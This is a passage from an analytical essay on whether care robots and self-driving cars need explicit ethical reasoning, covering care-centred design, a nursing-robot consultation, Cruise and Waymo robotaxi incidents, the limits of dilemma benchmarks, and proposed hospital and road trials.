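On this view, people should not delegate certain tasks to a robot, however well it reasons. Sitting with a dying patient and helping her decide whether to stop treatment are clear examples. The argument barely applies to a robot that fetches linen, and may even support using one if the nurse spends the time saved with patients.

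The human care that a robot would replace often falls short of the ideal. In her doctoral thesis, *Designing robots with care*, van Wynsberghe acknowledges that people need care around the clock, that some carers abuse patients and that staff are in short supply. The Andersons argue that for someone who wants to stay at home, the alternative to a robot may be no help at all. These problems are a good reason to build useful robots, but they don't make a robot any more attentive.

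In *What makes AI ‘intelligent’ and ‘caring’?*, De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues (2021) suggest judging the "ethical human-machine system" rather than the machine alone. A robot that reports refusals might work well on a ward where nurses have time to respond, but the same software might work badly on a ward where they do not.

### Designing a robot around care

Van Wynsberghe, who does not oppose care robots, proposed care-centred value-sensitive design in *Designing Robots for Care* (2012) as an alternative to programming ethics into them. In value-sensitive design, designers identify the values at stake in a technology and take account of them from the start. Her version builds on Tronto's ethics, and Coghlan, Lederman and Waycott describe it as influential.

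A set of slides from the Dutch engineering institute, KIVI's *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, lists what designers should examine:

1. **Context**: a hospital ward, a nursing home or a private home.
2. **Practice**: lifting, bathing, feeding, delivery or another task.
3. **Actors**: who takes part, including the patient, staff and family.
4. **Type of robot**: whether it enhances a carer's abilities, assists or replaces the carer.
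5. **Moral elements**: how attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity appear in the practice.

The same value can mean different things in different contexts and practices. For example, privacy during bathing is mostly about who can see the patient, while privacy during a medicine delivery may be about the label.

The method could affect the design of a robot for lifting patients, for example. A nurse who lifts a patient by hand can feel the patient flinch and talk to her. A powered suit that strengthens the nurse's arms would preserve this contact, but a machine that lifted the patient alone might not. Designers using the method could therefore prefer the suit even if the machine saved more staff time. The designers do the ethical reasoning while they design the robot, and the result is an implicit ethical agent.

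The method specifies what designers should examine but leaves them to decide how to weigh it, so two teams could reach different designs. It can also be hard to put into practice. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a Delft thesis on applying the method to robotics, Landuyt (2026) reports a continuing gap between the technical logic of efficiency and the relationships that care requires.

Van Wynsberghe says that designers can use the method outside healthcare only if the robot is part of a care practice. A robotaxi overtaking a cyclist is probably not part of one, so people who want good design instead of explicit ethics in self-driving vehicles need a different method.

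### What nurses and patients feared from a lifting robot

The German project PfleKoRo is an example of ethical design in practice. It is developing a robot, based on a model from the company KUKA, to help nurses turn and hold bedridden patients. In *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022) followed BS 8611, a British standard for the ethical design of robots, rather than van Wynsberghe's method. They identified risks, wrote requirements to reduce them and chose a way to check each requirement.

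In 2021 they held three online focus groups with 16 nurses, nine from a nursing home and seven from hospitals. They also interviewed four intensive-care patients and four relatives. The nurses discussed a description of how the robot would work, and the patients and relatives watched a short video. None of the participants had used the robot.

The participants' worries included these:

- **Dignity**: patients might feel like items on a production line.
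- **Autonomy**: an employer who had paid for the robot might press nurses to use it, and patients might lose abilities they no longer exercised.
- **Privacy**: cameras could record patients' bodies or let managers monitor staff.
- **Relationships**: a nurse might pay more attention to the robot than to the patient.
- **Safety**: the robot could injure skin or break a bone, and would not point out a wound as a colleague would.

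Asked to name up to three of the most important issues, the nurses mentioned safety ten times and the effort of using the robot eight times. They mentioned relationships and privacy once each. Six of the eight patients and relatives worried about staffing, including the danger that hospitals would count the robot as a nurse. Patients otherwise raised few concerns. One said the robot is "never in a bad mood", and another said she would not be afraid as long as a person was there too.

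The low priority given to relationships does not refute care ethics, because this robot is meant to work beside a nurse. Patients and relatives might have answered differently about a robot that worked alone. The sample was also small, and their interviews covered ethics only briefly.

| Risk | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The robot makes more errors with some groups of people | It must work equally well with male and female voices, different accents and different skin colours |
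| A humanlike appearance deceives patients | Its design should look functional and reflect what it can technically do |
| The robot takes too much control | Engineers should limit learning without human supervision and keep the algorithms checkable |
| Cameras and microphones invade privacy | The robot should process personal data only with consent, collect no more than it needs and delete the data straight after use |

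A robot can meet all of these requirements without reasoning about ethics. Engineers can check most of them by testing the hardware and software, and lawyers can check the rules on data.

Consultation also had limits. The risk that the robot might misjudge the position of a dark-skinned patient's leg was identified in the literature, but no participant mentioned it. Some nurses wanted the robot to have a name and look less industrial so that it would not frighten patients, which conflicts with the requirement for a plainly functional design. Nielsen and colleagues had to decide such matters themselves, much as people who write explicit rules do.

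### Cars that slow down early

Many engineers reject ethical programming for cars because they think a well-designed car will never need it. David Twohig, a former director at Waymo, says journalists and philosophers discuss trolley problems but engineers do not, because a self-driving car must never get into one. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), he explained that engineers design the car so that it never reacts too late, the way a human might. Volvo Autonomous Solutions takes a similar view.

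Simple arithmetic shows the strength of this argument. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². At 50 km/h, the car needs 23 metres to stop and would hit the child at about 45 km/h. If it had already slowed to 30 km/h because the van blocked its view, it would stop just in time, with no need to decide whether to swerve into somebody else.

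However, Twohig describes a design goal, and robotaxis have still been in crashes. Formosa and Ryan accept that safer cars will face fewer dilemmas but argue that some will remain, because another vehicle can fail or a person can appear without warning.

Avoiding dilemmas also requires somebody to decide how much delay to accept for protection against an unlikely event. If the child might step out only five metres ahead, the car could travel at no more than about 19 km/h to be able to stop in time. Passing a 100-metre row of parked vans takes about 7 seconds at 50 km/h, 12 seconds at 30 km/h and 19 seconds at 19 km/h.

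The engineers' argument therefore works against software that chooses victims in a crash, but it does not apply to the risks of ordinary driving. Those risks still do not require the car to do the ethical reasoning, because a company could set the speed for passing parked vans in advance, just as it could set a following distance. Rosas defends moral reasoning for future machines, but he thinks that even in trolley-type dilemmas a car should follow the law as an implicit ethical agent.

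### Who answers for harm

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller, who want responsibility for a machine to stay "tethered to humans". Critics fear that calling a robot a moral agent will weaken that human responsibility. Formosa and Ryan distinguish three worries: people may blame the robot instead of its makers, nobody may be fully responsible for what it does, and no one can meaningfully punish it.

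The Andersons agree with the critics about blame. They say that their robots lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible, and that designers and builders should be blamed for a robot's unethical behaviour. The two sides still disagree about whether explicit ethics makes it easier or harder to identify the people at fault.

Suppose a robot waits too long to tell a nurse that a patient has refused her heart medicine, and the patient collapses. If the robot follows a written rule and logs its inputs, investigators can check whether the rule allowed the delay, the doctor underestimated the danger or the robot failed to register the refusal. A different person may be responsible in each case. If the robot relies on a language model or a learned reward, investigators may learn only that it waited. Explicit ethics therefore makes responsibility clearer if people can read the criteria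 and the log, but may obscure it otherwise.

Even a readable rule does not determine who should be liable for harm. Ethicists may have supplied the verdicts behind the rule, engineers may have written the software, and the hospital may have given final approval, so each group can blame the others. One nurse in the PfleKoRo study expected that the nurse would be liable if nobody had controlled the robot properly.

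Formosa and Ryan think the law can close such gaps by making manufacturers or owners liable, or by requiring everyone who uses a self-driving vehicle to pay into a common insurance scheme. They compare the owner of a robot to the owner of a dog, who can be responsible for what the dog does without controlling its every movement. Insurance would compensate an injured cyclist, but it might not satisfy her if she wanted a particular person punished. Liability and insurance rules like these work the same way whether or not the machine has explicit ethics.

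### Moral agents and ethical criteria

Some of these objections are that a machine cannot be a moral agent because it has no feelings, cannot deserve blame and cannot take responsibility for a patient. Fossa accepts this and prefers to see the machines as tools that carry out tasks within moral limits that people set. A program can compare two people's risks, or apply an "unless" clause about consent, without being a moral agent in any deeper sense.

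Other objections apply to the use of ethical criteria itself, and they do not affect every proposal equally.

| Objection | What it targets | Proposals it affects most | Proposals it affects least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines have no feelings and cannot deserve blame | Moral agency | Robots whose makers suggest that they care | Risk planners and written rules |
| No ethical theory is widely accepted | Ethical criteria | Principles learned from ethicists, and weights for sharing risk | Rules that enforce settled law |
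| Fixed rules and human supervision are enough | Ethical criteria | Medication-reminder robots | Cars that must act before anyone can step in |
| Good care needs a human relationship | Delegation of the task | Any robot that replaces a nurse in conversation or personal care | Cars and delivery robots |
| A well-designed car avoids dilemmas | Ethical criteria in crashes | The ethical knob and software for unavoidable collisions | Planners that share risk in ordinary driving |
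| A small change can reverse the ethics | Ethical criteria in a few lines of code | Ethical governors | Fixed mechanical limits |
| Nobody can tell who is at fault | Both | Language models and learned rewards | Written rules with logs |

The moratorium that van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose depends on what a manufacturer claims, so it does not match these distinctions. It would stop a company from selling a reminder robot as "ethical", even if the robot only applied a short list of published rules. It would still let a company sell the Munich planner as safety software, although that planner weighs a cyclist's risk against a passenger's every time it chooses a path.

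## What incidents and tests show

When a robot or car harms someone, investigators can ask whether the machine misperceived the situation, whether a rule was missing or wrong, or whether the machine gave too little weight to someone's interests. Explicit ethical reasoning is meant to improve how the machine weighs interests. It may also help where nobody wrote a rule, but it depends on the same perceptions as the rest of the machine.

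In the best-documented robotaxi incidents, the car had already stopped. What mattered was whether it then moved or stayed where it was.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, also hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 km/h.

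Cruise's software was designed to keep the car still after some collisions and pull it out of traffic after others, depending on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software misclassified this collision as a side impact, so it pulled the car over. The company updated the collision-detection software and said the new version would have kept the car still.

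On this account, the car's perception failed. A consequence engine like the one in Winfield's robots would probably have failed too, because it would have simulated the car with nobody underneath and scored pulling over as safe.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, identified further problems with the car from two reports Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car began to move again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could intervene. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. Koopman, a safety engineer, argues that a car should establish where every vulnerable road user is before it moves, and wait briefly for remote help. He suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced Cruise's design.

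If so, the designers had already chosen between people's interests. Pulling over quickly spares other drivers a delay but endangers anyone who may be under the car. If the software had estimated a 1% chance that somebody was there, almost any way of weighing the risks would have favoured waiting, because the car was already in the lane nearest the kerb and pulling over gained little. But a fixed rule would have worked as well: after hitting something that may be a person, stay still until a human has checked.

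Before the collision, the woman crossed the Cruise car's lane and then entered the other driver's. While she was in the first lane, the Cruise car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's rule that drivers slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk. The Munich planner might have accelerated too, since a confident prediction would have brought its risk estimate close to zero.

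Exponent concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2024). Koopman replies that the software had predicted paths for the woman and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other. Exponent also found that the Cruise car would have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane the second time.

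### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving on too early after slowing or stopping for these buses.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why. The cars were designed not to hold up "priority vehicles", including buses. After an August update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes treated the car as blocking the school bus and moved it on. Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles in November so that staying stopped for the bus took priority. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

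Of these incidents, this one comes closest to a conflict between ethical principles. The aim of not obstructing others conflicted with the aim of protecting children, and the software prioritized the wrong one. A rulebook with the right order would have prevented the mistake, and the software did not need to work out that order because the law already set it.

The correct order also would not have prevented a later incident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026:

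1. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up students.
2. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A worker in Michigan answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out.
4. The car drove past the bus.

Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did. No one was hurt.

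The car had stopped correctly until a human supervisor, the safeguard that critics of explicit machine ethics rely on, gave it the wrong answer. A car with an ethical component that accepted the answer would also have driven on. If the component allowed for human error, the car might have waited, since a short delay does much less harm than hitting a child. A rule that a car may not pass until its own cameras show the stop arm folded away would also have made it wait.

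Another option was to restrict where or when the cars drive, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins prefer. By November 2025, Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Topka (2025) emailed Waymo on behalf of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

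On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The causes of the later incidents are still under investigation, so it's too early to say how many involved the wrong priorities.

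### An ambulance in Austin

A stationary robotaxi can also be dangerous. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked the path of an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin in which three people died and 15 were injured. The ambulance had to take another route, and a police officer then drove the car into a garage. Firefighters reported that up to five more Waymos were in the way nearby, according to *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz.

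That article does not explain why the car stayed there. It may have failed to detect the ambulance, lacked a rule for making room, or found no legal place to go. If the only way out was over a solid line, the car would have had to weigh a traffic rule against the needs of injured people. An explicit ethical agent could help with that decision, provided it recognised the emergency.

The ambulance and the school bus require opposite responses. A car that moves too readily may drive past children, while one that moves too slowly may delay an ambulance. A SLEEC rule could cover both cases by requiring the car to move when a priority vehicle needs the space, but to stay where it is for a school bus with its signals on. Detecting what the other vehicle needs is harder than writing the rule, and Waymo's cars misjudged what the buses needed.

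Authorities have mostly responded with operating requirements. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans. California's new rules give companies 30 seconds to answer emergency services and two minutes to clear an area that officials have closed to their cars, according to Centrum.cz. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that NHTSA said in July it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from manufacturers.

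### A delivery robot in a hospital corridor

There seems to be no comparable public record of incidents with nursing robots. Injuries during robotic surgery are better documented, but a surgeon controls those machines.

In 2008, Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi published a study of a delivery robot in an American hospital. Some staff complained that the robot kept going in busy corridors where they themselves stood aside for patients, and one said it had clipped her. Staff on the maternity ward liked the robot much better than staff on busier medical wards did.

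The main problem was a missing rule about who goes first. An ethical component could compare the urgency of a delivery with the inconvenience to a patient on a trolley, but the robot usually wouldn't know how urgent either journey was. A rule to stop and let people pass would solve most of the problem, but it would slow deliveries.

The table compares the five cases.

| Incident | What went wrong | Could explicit ethical reasoning have helped? | A simpler remedy |
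|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian | Software misread the collision, and no rule made it check for people before moving | Only if the software had registered that someone might be underneath | Stay still until a person has checked |
| Waymo cars pass school buses, autumn 2025 | Software misjudged whether it was in the way and ranked two aims wrongly | Yes, with the right ranking | A fixed rule to stay stopped |
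| Waymo car passes a bus, January 2026 | A remote worker gave a wrong answer | Only if it allowed for human error | Wait until the cameras show the stop arm folded away |
| Waymo car blocks an ambulance | Unknown | Possibly, if the car recognised the emergency | Faster remote help and closed areas |
| Delivery robot fails to give way | A missing rule | A little | Let people go first |

These cases give little support to the claim that cars and robots need to reason about ethics. But investigators can see failures like these, whereas they could not tell from any single incident that a planner routinely gives cyclists a little too much of the risk.

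### Safer than human drivers, but for whom?

Waymo's overall safety record is good. In a peer-reviewed paper published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's cars with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. They also had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, but this figure is less certain because such crashes are rare.

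A lower crash rate does not show whether a company shares risk fairly. Two fleets could each cause 60% fewer injuries than human drivers over the same distance, yet one could share risk less fairly than the other.

| | People in vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Fleet A | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Fleet B | 25 | 15 | 40 |

Fleet A gives most of the benefit to people in vehicles, while fleet B gives much more of it to pedestrians and cyclists. The total does not show which fleet is fairer. Kusano and colleagues' separate figures suggest that Waymo has not protected its passengers by putting pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk than human drivers do. They do not show whether another planner could protect cyclists even better by accepting a few seconds' delay.

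Crash statistics also omit some of the people affected. The school-bus violations that led to the 2025 recall did not count toward Waymo's crash rate because no child was hit. The rate also excludes patients who wait longer for an ambulance.

A collision in January 2026 shows another problem with using human drivers as the standard. A Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a tall parked vehicle and that the car had braked from about 27 km/h to less than 10 km/h before the impact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 23 km/h.

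The comparison is evidence that the car reacted well. But "the same situation" appears to include the same approach speed, and a careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time. If the car had braked equally hard over the same distance, it could have stopped from about 25 km/h:

```
√(27² − 10²) ≈ 25
```

The vehicle may therefore have been able to stop before hitting the child if it had approached about 2 km/h slower. Britain's standard of a "careful and competent" driver covers the choice of approach speed as well as reaction time. Assessing that choice requires a model of how fast such a driver would approach the school, and the model's designers would have to decide how much delay is reasonable.

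### Why ethical behaviour is hard to test

Testing whether a car stops for a red light is fairly easy because everyone agrees on the right answer. Nallur found no such agreement about machine ethics, and no generally accepted test cases.

Small differences in a test case can reverse the expected answer. Nallur describes a patient who refuses an antibiotic that could save his life. He says the accepted response is to try to change the patient's mind, because the patient may not foresee the consequences. In MedEthEx's version, the patient refuses on religious grounds, and the accepted response is to respect his decision. A test question that left out the patient's reason for refusing would have no right answer.

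Many researchers use moral dilemmas instead. Besides the trolley problem, Nallur lists three common ones:

- **The burning room**: should a robot risk destruction to save an object when it does not know how much its owner values it?
- **Cake or death**: should a robot bake a cake or kill someone, if it can influence what it will later count as good?
- **The lying dilemma**: may a healthcare robot lie to a patient to get her to exercise?

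*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that using moral dilemmas as benchmarks is a category mistake. A benchmark scores answers to a set of questions, so it needs correct answers. Philosophers design dilemmas so that they can change one detail at a time, see when people's intuitions change, and look for a principle that explains why. Philippa Foot, for example, introduced the trolley problem in 1967 to examine the ethics of abortion.

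LaCroix argues that scoring a car against the Moral Machine survey measures how closely it matches average opinion. A company could then use the score to advertise the car as ethical. He says that even if there are no moral facts and public opinion is therefore the best standard available, researchers should not present a measure of opinion as a measure of ethics.

LaCroix is right about the trolley problem, but his claim that dilemmas have no right answer by design is too broad. In "cake or death", killing someone is plainly wrong. The test is useful because it can reveal a program that changes its own values to make a choice easier. A regulator can also set the right answer by law, as with school buses, and then test whether cars comply. Such a test is misleading only if somebody calls it a test of ethics in general.

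Nallur thinks engineers will keep using dilemmas until someone offers another objective test. His comparison of ten systems shows that there was little other evidence in 2020. Researchers had evaluated one system only with users, three only in simulation, and two both ways. The other four had neither kind of evaluation.

GenEth's 88% is its rate of agreement with five ethicists, the 750 correct results for the rehabilitation robot show that its software follows its rules, and the 2,000 driving simulations estimate how a planner distributes harm. None of these tests measures whether a real patient or cyclist is better off. Formal verification does not measure this either, and it can be slow. Nallur reports that checking four properties of an autonomous aircraft took four days, which makes it hard to repeat the check whenever the rules or surroundings change.

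Dennis and Fisher noticed that most demonstrations give the system ready-made facts, so they also skip the step that failed in the Cruise collision, interpreting sensor data. The same step failed in 2018, when a self-driving test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. LaCroix notes that the software kept changing its classification of her and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A realistic test has to run from raw sensor data to the machine's actions.

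Some faults are too rare to find by driving. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that its collision-detection fault could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such collision, a company would have to drive about three times that distance, or 30 million to 300 million miles.

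### A trial in a hospital

No one appears to have published a comparison of the same robot or car in ordinary service with and without an ethical component. Such a comparison would be the most useful addition to the evidence. The version without the component should have sensible fixed rules, since outperforming a badly designed machine would show little about the component's value.

A hospital could test three versions of a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. The first would report every refusal to a nurse at once. The second would follow a doctor's advance instructions about which refusals can wait until morning. The third would weigh harm, benefit and autonomy, as the Andersons' robot does. Each ward would use each version for a month, in random order. All three versions would call a nurse immediately if a patient refused a medicine on a short list of critical ones.

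Researchers could measure:

- how long a nurse took to reach a patient who had refused an important medicine
- missed doses and any resulting harm, judged by doctors who did not know which version was in use
- how many calls nurses received, and how many they thought unnecessary
- how often the robot repeated a reminder after a clear refusal
- how much pressure patients felt
- whether results were worse for patients with dementia, hearing loss or a different first language

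A robot could reduce missed doses by pestering patients until they gave in. Patients, nurses and ethicists would therefore have to agree before the trial on how to judge a version that improved one result and worsened another. This agreement would not remove the ethical disagreement, but it would stop researchers from choosing the standard after seeing the results.

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose nurses reach 10% of these patients too late under one version, and the researchers want to detect a drop to 7% under another. They would need about 1,350 refusals for each version by the usual statistical standards, and more in practice, because refusals on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

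### A trial on the road

A road trial could compare a planner that uses ethical weights to distribute risk with one that has fixed safety margins, such as a gap of at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist and a lower speed past parked vans. Both would use the same car, sensors and predictions. At first, the ethical planner would run without controlling the car, so researchers could see where its choices differed from the other planner's. If those choices looked safe, the company would randomly assign one planner to each car each day, with a human safety driver on board.

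Crashes would be too rare to be the main measure. If a car with fixed margins injured a cyclist once every 5 million miles, detecting a 50% reduction would take roughly 220 million miles with each planner. Researchers would have to rely more on the following:

- the gap and speed when passing cyclists, and how long the car stayed close to them
- sudden braking or swerving by other road users
- near-misses with oncoming traffic
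- delays to passengers, other drivers and emergency vehicles
- how safe cyclists and pedestrians felt

They should also estimate each group's risk with a separate model, because the ethical planner's own harm formula would favour that planner.

Patients could refuse to take part in the hospital trial, but a cyclist could not avoid every test car. Public authorities would have to approve the road trial on her behalf, cap the risk that either planner could impose on her, and stop the trial if one planner proved clearly more dangerous than the other.
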